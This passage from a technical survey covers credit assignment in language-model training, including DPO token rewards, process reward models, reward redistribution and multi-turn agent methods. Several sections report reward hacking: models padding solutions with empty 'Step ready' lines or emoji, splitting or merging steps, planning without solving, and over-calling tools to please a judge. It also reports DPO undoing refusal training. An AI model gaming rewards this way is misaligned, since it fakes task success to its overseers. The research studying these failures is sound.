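The planet's name accounts for 1.39 of the 1.49 difference between the answers. The opening contributes nothing to the difference, although its probability can still drift because all tokens share the model's parameters. The ending is identical in both answers but follows a different word in each, so its gradients only partly cancel. DPO locates the error here because the answers differ only in the planet's name.

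Two sampled responses usually diverge after a few words, and from then on every token gets the full positive or negative weight. In the two-letter example, suppose the dataset contains only AA, preferred to BB. If both letters start out equally likely at each position, a small update gives the second A a reward half as large as the first A's, even though the second letter doesn't matter. If the dataset also contained AB preferred to BA equally often, the updates to the second letter's probabilities would cancel.

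Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, object that DPO penalizes an entire reasoning chain for a single mistake. As with REINFORCE, that is true of one update and misleading about the average. If both responses in every pair came from the reference model, DPO's expected first update is

$$2\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\big(P(y) - \tfrac12\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big],$$

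where $P(y)$ is the chance that $y$ beats another response from the same model. This is REINFORCE with the win rate as the score and a baseline of one half, so the updates to irrelevant tokens average to zero. The guarantee covers only the first update. DPO keeps using the same pairs as the policy moves away from the model that wrote them, and many developers start from public datasets that other models wrote.

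### Do the token rewards find errors?

The original evidence that DPO assigns credit to individual tokens is a few examples. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the offer from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The token rewards changed mainly at the altered words. The words after "250k" kept reasonable values, and the reward changed again at the second error. Two more pairs gave similar results, with "busted knee" and "iPhone" as the wrong words.

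Three pairs are too few to show a general ability, and Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues describe the result as qualitative. The altered words also plainly contradicted the posts, so a subtle error in a long argument would be a harder test.

Other researchers have published examples that count against DPO's token rewards. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, show a GSM8K problem on which a DPO-trained model gave large rewards to line breaks in both the chosen and the rejected solution, but not to important amounts such as "$7" and "$133." They explain that the log-ratio depends on how likely the policy is to write a token, and an imperfect policy can be confident and wrong. They add that dividing by the reference model's probability can produce outliers. In an example from *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large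 Language Models* (2025), DPO's rewards were nearly uniform across tokens, although several wrong tokens, including "13," got lower ones. Both works propose rival methods, and single examples are weak evidence either way.

Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, suggest that such noise occurs early in training. They found that the set of tokens with the largest implicit rewards changed considerably during DPO training, and that the ranking settled only gradually. The rewards also fluctuated more where the reference model was more uncertain about the next token (rank correlation 0.86). But Zhao and colleagues measured the ranking's agreement with the final checkpoint, and this agreement has to become perfect by the end of training even if the final ranking is wrong.

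Se-DPO gives more weight to tokens with large implicit rewards and updates the weights throughout training. With one set of preference labels, it raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, from 40.8 percent under DPO to 50.6 percent. The token rewards evidently carry some usable information, but the score on MT-Bench, a test that includes multi-turn conversations, fell from 8.2 to 6.9.

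Comparing token rewards with human-labeled errors is a more direct test. ProcessBench contains mathematics solutions in which experts marked the first wrong step, if there was one. Its F1 score, out of 100, is high only if a method both finds the errors and accepts the correct solutions. The benchmark can help test the claim in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) that a log-ratio trained on outcomes provides process rewards at no extra cost.

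Gao and colleagues trained DPO reward models on pairs of right and wrong solutions and scored each step by summing its token rewards. For comparison, they trained the same kind of log-ratio to predict the final outcome from each partial solution. The table also gives each model's accuracy at choosing the best of 4, 16 or 64 complete solutions, which requires only whole-response scores.

| Base model | Choosing a solution: DPO | Choosing a solution: trained on unfinished text | First-error F1: DPO | First-error F1: trained on unfinished text |
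|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.3 | 28.1 | 27.8 | 39.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.7 | 8.6 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.9 | 20.7 | 31.9 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.7 | 46.8 | 42.4 | 45.6 |

The two kinds of training ranked complete solutions about equally well, but in the three smaller models DPO was clearly worse at locating errors. This is expected if preferences determine a response's total reward but not how it is divided among tokens. Both methods use log-ratios as rewards, so the weakness comes from how DPO trains them rather than from the form of the reward. However, the ProcessBench solutions are formatted differently from the training data, which may explain part of the gap. A later section covers how well implicit rewards generalize.

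Gao and colleagues also added the DPO token rewards to GRPO's outcome advantages. Compared with GRPO alone, average accuracy rose from 33.5 to 34.3 percent with Qwen3-8B and from 4.2 to 4.5 percent with the 1-billion-parameter Llama. It fell from 14.5 to 14.0 percent with Qwen3-0.6B and from 9.8 to 8.8 percent with the 3-billion-parameter Llama. These small, mixed changes suggest that the token rewards did not locate errors reliably.

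*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) reports a similar F1 of 43.2 for a DPO-trained model based on Llama 3.1 8B. The model scored 72.1 on grade-school problems but 26.7 on the hardest set. A model trained on labeled steps averaged 78.3, but it is nine times as large, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

DPO's running totals did better in another of Nikulkov's tests. Given only the first half of each response in a pair, DPO-trained models identified the preferred response 74 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the base model. Ordinary reward models, which train only on complete responses, did so 48 to 60 percent of the time. With full responses, ordinary reward models were more accurate, at 84 to 94 percent compared with 78 to 84 percent for DPO. The sum of token rewards over half a response can therefore be informative even when the individual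 rewards are unreliable.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues also showed that searching for the most probable response under an optimal DPO policy is equivalent to searching for the response with the highest reward after subtracting the KL penalty. Beam search that kept the five most probable partial summaries at each step raised win rates by 10 to 15 percent over ordinary generation. Wider searches did worse and produced much longer summaries. The result supports the use of partial sums, but it doesn't test whether the reward for any particular word is right.

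### Why chosen responses can become less probable

DPO often makes the chosen response less probable, even though it trains the model to prefer that response. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that DPO sharply reduced the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses. The loss can still decrease because it depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, which widens if the rejected response's log-probability falls faster.

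At $\beta = 0.1$, an implied preference of 73 percent requires the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses to differ by 10, so the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one must grow by a factor of about 22,000. In the planet example, "Mercury" started at a probability of 0.60, so it can grow by a factor of at most 1.67. If the probabilities for the rest of the sentence stayed the same, the probability of "Venus" would have to fall by a factor of about 13,000.

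Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues argue that a fall is to be expected under common practice. For responses drawn from the reference model, the average implicit reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big).$$

The average reward of the reference model's own samples is zero at the start and negative as soon as the policy changes. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO, so those responses resemble its own samples and their average reward should fall. When Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning, the chosen responses' rewards stayed above zero. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO makes an individual response more likely if it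 wins more often than the current policy implies. A response that won one comparison can therefore become less likely if it usually loses.

Neither account covers which responses gain the lost probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied that question in *Unintentional Unalignment*, using a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never," the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes." In other runs, such as training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No," the probability moved to harmless variants like lowercase "yes."

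This happens because the model computes each word's logit as the dot product of a vector for the word and a vector for the current text, and similar words have similar vectors. DPO moves the text's vector in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected one's. Suppose, to simplify, that the vectors have one coordinate, which measures how affirmative a word is, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the difference is +1, so training moves the text's vector toward "Yes." If "Yes," "No" and "Never" start at 10, 60 and 30 percent, a move of one unit changes them to 51, 41 and 8 percent. "No" is now more than five times as likely as "Never," up from twice as likely, which lowers the loss, but "Yes" has become the most likely answer.

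For longer responses, Razin and colleagues used the model's internal states across the chosen and rejected responses to score their similarity. On subsets of two preference datasets, higher scores were associated with larger drops in the chosen responses' probability, while in the least similar pairs that probability rose. The edit distance between the two texts did not predict the effect.

DPO can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, using pairs of its own responses. For more than 70 percent of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so DPO was lowering the probability of one refusal to favor another. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. Training only on the 5 percent of pairs whose responses were least similar, after adjusting for length, prevented the fall. Adding a loss term that trains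 the model to imitate the chosen response also prevented it, but raised refusals less than filtering the pairs did.

These results make DPO's token rewards harder to interpret. A negative reward on a word in a chosen response may mean only that training has shifted probability toward other responses, so a word's reward is meaningful only when compared with the rewards of alternative words.

### The gap between reward and generation

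A policy can rank a pair of responses correctly and still write poorly, because it has to generate each response from the beginning. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen et al., 2025) traces part of the problem to DPO's equal weighting of tokens. Early tokens shape everything that follows, and the model is least certain about them, but they contribute only a small part of the summed reward in a long response. DPO can therefore widen the reward gap between two complete responses while their openings still have nearly equal rewards.

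To see where in a response the difference in quality arises, Xiao, Chen and colleagues cut 1,000 pairs of responses at various points, had a model finish them, and scored the results with a reward model. Completions of the preferred response scored higher even when the cut came early. The difference grew as the cut moved later, but by less and less.

To fix this, they cut the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one before training. They found that the preferred response was still preferred in 91 to 99 percent of pairs. The table compares ordinary DPO with DPO on the shortened pairs. The first AlpacaEval 2 figure corrects for the judge's bias toward long responses, and Arena-Hard is a set of difficult user requests.

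| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected (percent) | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected (percent) | Arena-Hard (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base | 12.9 to 24.7 | 10.6 to 17.7 | 11.2 to 14.6 |
| Llama-3-8B base | 16.9 to 28.4 | 14.4 to 21.4 | 18.6 to 25.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 65.9 to 70.4 | 63.3 to 58.2 | 36.3 to 29.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 78.4 to 79.7 | 76.1 to 72.2 | 61.2 to 61.7 |

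The gains are large for the two base models and mixed for the two that had already learned to follow instructions. They are hard to attribute to better credit for early tokens, because cutting both responses to the same length also removes any length difference between them, and all four trained models wrote shorter responses than under ordinary DPO. A control that shortened the responses without equalizing their lengths would help separate the effect of early-token credit from the effect of length.

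## Rewards for steps, segments and turns

A training program can treat the parts of a response differently in two ways that are easy to confuse. It can estimate how much each part contributed to the outcome reward, as PPO's critic and VinePPO do. This leaves the goal of training unchanged, and only the accuracy of the estimate can vary. Alternatively, it can add new rewards for the parts themselves, such as a point for every correct step. This changes the goal, because the policy can now earn reward from steps that don't lead to a right answer.

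Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write the objective for step rewards as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k(x, y_{\le \tau_k})\Big],$$

where $K$ is the number of steps in the response and $\tau_k$ is the position of the last token in step $k$.

The unit can also be a segment longer than a step. Zhang describes Segment Policy Optimization, which cuts a solution where the reasoning moves to a new subproblem and samples continuations at the cuts. It estimates each segment's credit for the outcome and adds no separate reward.

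### Process reward models

A process reward model (PRM) scores a step in a solution, given the problem and the solution through that step. Developers train it as a classifier on steps labeled right or wrong, and they get these labels in several ways.

People can judge every step, as they did for the dataset PRM800K. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM on this dataset in *Stop Summation*, and it reached an F1 of 57.5 on ProcessBench, the error-finding test described earlier. Math-Shepherd, a PRM trained on automatic labels, scored 31.5, although it started from a different base model.

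The automatic method uses sampling instead of a human judge to label each step. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a model write eight continuations from the end of each step and labeled the step correct if any continuation reached the right answer.

Human and automatic labels can disagree about the same step. In the earlier example about primes, a policy that lists 1 as a prime still reaches the right answer a quarter of the time. A person would mark that step wrong, but an automatic method that labels a step correct if any of eight continuations succeeds would label it correct about 90 percent of the time. The person judges whether the step is true, and the sampling tests whether the policy can still reach the right answer, so neither label measures the step's advantage.

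### Splitting one score among tokens

Redistribution divides an ordinary reward model's score among the tokens of a response. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides it in proportion to attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each token when it computes its output. The method averages the weights from the reward model's last layer and rescales them to add up to 1 over the response. A token with weight $\alpha_t$ gets the reward $\alpha_t\, r(x,y)$.

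RED (reward redistribution), from Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, instead runs the reward model's output layer at every token and pays each token the change in the score:

$$\tilde r_t = r(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x, y_{<t}).$$

Li, Li and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse. The response, which begins with "Yes", scores 0.8, and RED gives the largest reward to the word "Yes".

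RED is a case of the potential-based shaping described earlier, with the reward model's score for the unfinished text as the potential, so it leaves the best policy unchanged.

Chan and colleagues also appeal to shaping, but their potential contains the final score, which the text so far does not determine. A simpler argument is that the attention weights add up to 1, so every response keeps its total reward and every policy keeps its expected score.

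Training may not find the best policy even if attention-based rewards leave that policy unchanged. PPO credits a token only with the rewards from that token onward, which is harmless if the token can't affect earlier rewards. But attention-based rewards give earlier tokens shares of the final score, which later tokens help determine. If the last token decides the score but 90 percent of the attention falls on the tokens before it, the last token gets only a tenth of the update it should.

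RED avoids this problem. With λ = 1, a token's return is the final score minus the reward model's score just before the token, so the earlier score acts as a baseline. This baseline reduces noise only if the reward model can score unfinished text accurately. In Nikulkov's tests, ordinary reward models did little better than chance at picking the better of two half-finished responses.

Li, Li and colleagues report that, on question answering, RED outperformed PPO with all three base models they tried, while the attention method did worse than plain PPO. They suggest that attention does not capture what the reward model's score depends on. Chan and colleagues found that the attention method made training faster and more stable in three other settings, so its value seems to depend on the task.

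### When more steps earn more reward

Step scores from a PRM usually aren't changes in potential. If training adds them up, a solution with five steps at 0.6 each earns 3.0, and one with ten steps at 0.6 each earns 6.0, even if both are equally good. If each step earned only the change in score since the previous one, a filler step that left the score at 0.6 would earn nothing.

Gao, Xu and colleagues observed this exploit when they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on mathematics problems. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the trained model wrote a few plausible steps and then a long run of empty ones, such as "Step ready" and "Step nothing," and an emoji. The PRM scored the empty steps at 0.12 to 0.20, and the rewards for the response totaled 146.42. The reward for a correct answer was 5, about the same as for 42 steps at 0.12.

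Researchers tested two ways to keep filler steps from adding reward. Clip subtracts a threshold from each step's score and sets any positive result to zero, so a step can lose reward but never gain it. Delta subtracts the next step's score from each step's score. The return from any step onward is then that step's score plus the reward for a right answer, so later filler adds nothing.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH (percent) |
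|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90 |
| Right answer only | 30.58 |
| Right answer plus summed step scores, after one epoch | 11.16 |
| With Clip | 30.30 |
| With Delta | 30.68 |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.44 |

The remedies stopped the collapse, but the repaired step scores added less than one point to what the answer checker achieved alone.

Models can also exploit other ways of combining step scores. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that when part of the reward was the share of correct steps, models split simple operations into many small steps. With one wrong step, the share is 0.80 for a five-step solution and 0.95 for a twenty-step one. When the method divided each step's reward by the number of steps, models put the whole solution into a single step. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), rewards from ordinary PRMs rose quickly while outputs became repetitive and accuracy fell.

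### Replacing the sum with the minimum

Cheng and colleagues blame the sum itself. Developers who use a PRM to choose among finished solutions commonly rank each solution by its worst step, and PURE (process supervised reinforcement learning) applies the same rule in training. If $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are the step scores and step $w$ has the lowest, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w, \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

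In practice PURE uses a smooth version. It multiplies each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores, and then adds up the results as usual:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i.$$

As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, only the worst step keeps its score. Cheng and colleagues used $T = 0.1$, which scored higher than 0.01 or 1 in a shorter test.

A response about rotating a complex number illustrates the difference. Its first three steps describe what to do, and the other six carry it out, with errors. The table leaves out the baseline and the KL penalty.

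| Step | PRM score | Return, summed | Return, exact minimum | Return, smooth version (T = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 | −0.14 |
| 2, planning | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 | −0.19 |
| 3, planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 | −0.23 |
| 4, solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 | −0.27 |
| 5, solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 | −0.32 |
| 6, solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 | −0.21 |
| 7, solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 | −0.25 |
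| 8, solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 9, solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.05 |

Under the sum, training strengthens the planning steps and weakens every solving step, including step 4, which the PRM rated highly. The model learned to plan without solving. When given a trigonometric expression to evaluate, it wrote seven steps with headings about which identities to apply and never calculated anything. Under the smooth minimum, every step loses probability, and the first wrong step loses the most.

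The experiments used RLOO on about 8,000 mathematics problems. One set of runs used only the PRM, another used only an answer checker, and a third used the PRM on every problem and the checker on a tenth of them. With summed scores, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average score had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training. With the minimum score instead of the sum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on five benchmarks.

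| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Answer checker only | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| PRM only, minimum | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| PRM plus some checked answers, minimum | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

The runs with a PRM also reached the checker-only run's accuracy on MATH-500, one of the five benchmarks, in about 30 percent of the training steps, though this comparison leaves out the cost of PRM800K's human labels. The combined reward led on all three models, but its 5-point average lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is weaker evidence than it looks because 4.5 of those points come from one benchmark, AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. The model scored 82.5 percent on it, compared with 60.0 percent for the checker-only run.

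The minimum removes the incentive to add steps but creates one to omit them, since an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. With the PRM alone, training eventually failed at around step 270, when the model began to answer with "Thank you," "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Cheng and colleagues explain that the PRM reads from left to right, so its score for such a line can't reflect the lack of a solution after it. A baseline that penalized responses with more steps also failed, because it led the model to write whole solutions as one step. Checking a tenth of the answers kept training stable in the main runs. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards, however, training collapsed within five updates after the checker began to accept long, repetitive responses as correct.

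The minimum also handles corrected errors badly. In the solution that lists 1 as a prime and later removes it, the error is still the worst step. Everything up to the error gets its low score, and the later observation that corrects the answer gets no reward from the PRM.

Each kind of task may also need its own step-reward design. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports several ways of dividing and scoring steps, including AI judges and rules that checked intermediate values, none of which helped on either of two datasets.

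### Why one score says little about a turn

Many models now act as agents, which call tools, read the results and continue. A turn is one complete response by the model, followed by whatever the tool or website returns. Zhang gives typical sizes:

| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 1 | 10,000 to more than 30,000 |
| Using websites (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
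| Repairing software (SWE-bench) | 20 to more than 100 | 100,000 to more than 500,000 |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

Research has followed this shift. Of the 56 credit assignment methods in Zhang's survey, 21 address reasoning within a single response, 31 address agents or both, and 4 address several agents working together.

When a whole episode gets one score, a wrong tool call in turn 3 gets the same weight as each of the dozens of sensible turns after it. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) measured this mix of good and bad turns by having an AI judge label every turn Qwen3.5-9B took while editing film trailers. When the model only had to select shots, the judge rated 55 percent of turns positive and 9 percent negative. When it had to add sound and transitions, which took 87 turns on average, the judge rated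 17 percent positive and 36 percent negative. Training on the final score alone improved results on this long task by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and on each of the three shorter tasks by at least 0.15. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the mix of good and bad turns is only one possible reason for the smaller gain.

As with tokens, the uniform weight is right on average when the samples are fresh, but it is noisy. Zhang points out that the noise depends on the task and the policy as well as on the number of turns. But the remedies that work for written solutions are harder to apply to agents. VinePPO's repeated continuations require restoring an earlier state, and a website may have changed since the agent used it. A PRM needs steps that someone can judge, but the value of a search query may be unclear until the results arrive.

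These difficulties make the turn a convenient middle unit. *TRACE* (2026) argues for dividing episodes at tool calls because each call changes what the agent knows. *VETTA* (2026) uses one critic to estimate credit at two levels. It gives each turn an advantage, then adjusts the credit for individual tokens up or down from that value.

### SeeUPO: updating the last turn first

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SeeUPO*, treat each turn as a separate player that makes one choice, with all players sharing the final score. The method samples several episodes per task and gives each episode an advantage $\hat A$, its score minus the group average. It then updates the policy on the last turn of the episodes, then on the turn before, and so on back to the first. After each update it multiplies the episode's weight by the importance ratio of the turn it has just trained:

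$$M^{T+1} = \hat A, \qquad M^{t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a^t \mid x, a^{1:t-1})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a^t \mid x, a^{1:t-1})}\; M^{t+1}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of turns, $a^t$ is the response at turn $t$, and $M^{t+1}$ is the weight used to update turn $t$.

Suppose an agent searches and then answers. After a certain search it answers correctly half the time, and the group average is also 0.5, so the search gets an average weight of zero. Updating the answer turn raises the chance of a right answer to 0.6. The ratios of new to old probability are then 1.2 for right answers and 0.8 for wrong ones, and multiplying by them changes the search's average weight to 0.5 × 1.2 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = +0.1. The weight now reflects how well the improved policy can use the search results.

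Hu and colleagues prove by backward induction that this order leads to the best possible policy, since the policy at each turn is optimal given that the policies at later turns already are. The proof assumes a separate policy for each turn, but in practice all turns share one set of parameters, so updating the policy for turn 1 also changes it for turn 10. They acknowledge this gap and argue that a large model has enough capacity to behave differently at each turn, which is plausible but not part of the proof.

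They also claim that no mainstream method without a critic has such a guarantee over several turns. For GRPO the reason is clipping, which treats positive and negative weights differently, so the error from using the same baseline at every turn no longer averages out as it does in plain REINFORCE. The claim is weaker for RLOO, because their analysis finds that REINFORCE with a group baseline converges when later rewards are not discounted. They exclude it because they consider that condition hard to meet over several turns, but an agent task with one final score and a discount factor of 1 meets it.

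The experiments used AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, and the multi-turn part of BFCL v4, a test of tool use, with at most 10 steps per episode. The table shows the average success rate on the two, in percent.

| Method | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.2 | 30.2 |
| PPO | 42.8 | 39.4 |
| GRPO | 40.9 | 42.4 |
| GSPO | 37.4 | 39.3 |
| SeeUPO, last turn first | 53.1 | 60.8 |
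| SeeUPO, first turn first | – | 55.2 |
| SeeUPO, random order | – | 42.3 |
| SeeUPO, last turn first, no normalization | – | 47.1 |
| SeeUPO, last turn first, normalized by group | – | 60.3 |

The gains are large, and SeeUPO took only about 1.5 times as long per training step as GRPO. But the theorem explains only part of the gains. Updating the first turn first, which loses the guarantee of reaching the best policy, still beat GRPO by almost 13 points. Normalizing advantages within each group breaks the guarantee but barely lowered the score, while leaving them unnormalized, which the theory permits, lowered it by nearly 14 points. The GSPO baseline was also at a disadvantage because Hu and colleagues set every method's clipping limits at 0.2, at least 500 times as wide as the limits GSPO's designers used.

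SeeUPO does little to separate good turns from bad ones within an episode. Its ratios are always positive, so every turn of a failed episode gets a negative weight.

### Turn rewards that fade out

Zhao, Cao and Hu tried to make that separation by adding rewards. In their trailer-editing experiments, an AI judge scored each turn, and training added the normalized score, weighted by 0.5, to GRPO's advantage for the episode. One run kept the weight fixed for all 50 updates. Another reduced it to zero between updates 20 and 30, after which only the final score counted. A different AI model judged the finished edits.

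| Training | Average score, all tasks | Score on the long task | Episodes cut off at the limit | Tool calls per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.284 | 0.152 | 1.5% | 61 |
| Final score only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.3% | 52 |
| Turn rewards, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 44.1% | 166 |
| Turn rewards, fading weight | 0.447 | 0.293 | 6.2% | 100 |

With a fixed weight, the model learned to keep inspecting footage and calling tools, which the judge rewarded, and it often ran out of budget before delivering an edit. Its turn rewards kept rising after update 30 while its final scores fell. Fading the weight preserved much of the careful inspection, and the model ran out of budget far less often. On the three shorter tasks, fading did about as well as training on the final score alone, averaging 0.568 compared with 0.559. Most of the benefit therefore came from the long task, whose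 validation set had only 26 examples from six films.

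## Sample efficiency in theory and experiment

A training method is sample-efficient if it reaches a given quality with few responses or few labels. Token rewards carry more information than one score per response, so they should reduce the number needed. Theorists have shown that the reduction can be very large or close to zero, depending on what the learner observes and what it can assume about the rewards. In experiments, the reduction depends heavily on how accurate the token-level signal is.

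### An exponential gap when token rewards are visible

The strongest theoretical case for token rewards comes from Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, who also developed Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO). In their example, a strong language model $\pi^*$ acts as the judge. A response scores $\log \pi^*(y \mid x)$, and each token's reward is its own term in that sum, $\log \pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. The learner submits responses of $T$ tokens from a vocabulary of $m$ tokens, and has to find the one that the judge considers most probable. Suppose that this response has a probability of at least $m^{-\xi}$, where a smaller $\xi$ means a more confident judge. According to their proposition, the number of responses the learner may have to submit is

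$$m^{T}\ \text{with whole-response scores}, \qquad m^{\min(\xi+1,\,T)}\ \text{with token rewards}.$$

Token rewards help because adding a token never raises a text's probability, so once the probability of a response's opening falls below $m^{-\xi}$, the learner can rule out every response that begins that way. With only a total score, the learner can't tell where a response went wrong.

Suppose a response has 20 positions, each filled with one of two letters, and the best response has probability 1/8. The learner may need about a million whole-response scores, but no more than 320 responses with token rewards. Up to eight openings of each length can have a probability of 1/8 or more, and each has two continuations, which gives 20 × 8 × 2 = 320. The proof's figure of 16 is too low because it undercounts the openings that the learner may have to try. The gap is still exponential with the corrected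 figure.

The result assumes that the learner receives a reward for every token, which ordinary training does not provide. It therefore compares learning with different amounts of feedback, and doesn't show that treating tokens as actions helps when the feedback is the same. It also assumes that the learner can't use the score of one response to learn about similar responses. But a language model uses the same parameters for all texts, so what it learns from one solution can carry over to another.

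Under RTO's own guarantee, whole-response feedback can be enough to learn efficiently, without observed token rewards. The theoretical version estimates those rewards from comparisons of whole responses, assuming that each token's reward is a weighted sum of known features. If the data cover the responses that the best policy would write, the learned policy's shortfall relative to that policy typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

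### When totals are enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, reach a more general result of this kind. They consider a fixed dataset of $n$ episodes in which the learner sees only the sum of the step rewards. From a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, which includes the true one, the learner picks the function whose step rewards best add up to the recorded totals. It then labels every step with that function and runs any algorithm that needs step rewards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in a policy's estimated score is at most a constant times

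$$T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad C(\pi) = \max_{s,a}\frac{P_\pi(s,a)}{P_{\text{old}}(s,a)}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, and $P_\pi(s,a)$ is the chance that policy $\pi$ reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$. $P_{\text{old}}$ is the same chance under the policy that collected the data. $C(\pi)$ measures coverage and is large if $\pi$ often visits state-action pairs that are rare in the data. The amount of data needed to learn from true step rewards depends on the same ratio, so learning from totals requires at most a polynomial factor in $T$ more data.

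When paths cross, totals can expose errors that rate one step too high and the next too low. Suppose a driver takes one of two roads to a junction and one of two roads out, and records only the total time. If the records cover all four routes, the driver can work out how much slower one road in is than the other, and the same for the roads out. The driver can't tell how a constant is split between the two halves, but that doesn't affect the choice of route.

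Text has no junctions, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each unfinished response. Coverage of states and actions is therefore the same as coverage of whole responses, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge when they apply their result to DPO at the token level. In the earlier example of a 1,000-token response whose tokens each became 1 percent more probable, $C(\pi)$ is at least about 21,000, and the same guarantee requires that many times more data than it would for the old policy. The standard guarantees for step rewards also depend on $C(\pi)$. For text, then, the theorem puts the two kinds of feedback about equal, but both guarantees are weak.

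This result is compatible with the exponential gap because the error bound grows with $\log|\mathcal{R}|$, which is moderate if the learner knows a lot about the form of the reward. In Zhong and colleagues' example, almost any assignment of scores to responses is possible, so $\log|\mathcal{R}|$ grows roughly as $m^T$. Real language models fall somewhere between these cases, and neither theorem determines where.

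A learner that collects its own data faces similar limits. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that learning from total rewards takes only about $T$ times as many episodes as learning from step rewards if one distribution over states and actions covers every candidate policy reasonably well. The paper also rules out a general theorem that outcome rewards are as good as step rewards, using a two-step problem with known transitions and a reward that depends on $d$ features. About $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes with step rewards are enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy in this problem, while even a rough solution from total rewards takes a number of episodes that grows exponentially in $d$.

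They also warn against the common shortcut of fitting a reward model to the totals first and only then deciding what to explore. A learner that does this can get stuck where new episodes never correct the reward model's mistakes. The algorithm with the guarantee fits rewards and values together.

### Which step rewards are safe

When a checker scores only the final answer, the true reward for each earlier step is zero, so revealing it would add no information. Developers' step rewards are usually estimates of how promising a partial solution is. Jia and colleagues prove that using the advantages of any policy $\mu$ as step rewards preserves the best policy, because they add up to the true score minus $\mu$'s average score. Using $\mu$'s expected final scores as step rewards can change the best policy.

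For example, let $\mu$ generate two letters, each equally likely to be A or B. AA scores 1, AB scores 0, and BA and BB each score 0.9.

| Response | True score | Sum of expected scores after each letter | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1.0 | 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 | −0.2 + 0.5 = +0.3 |
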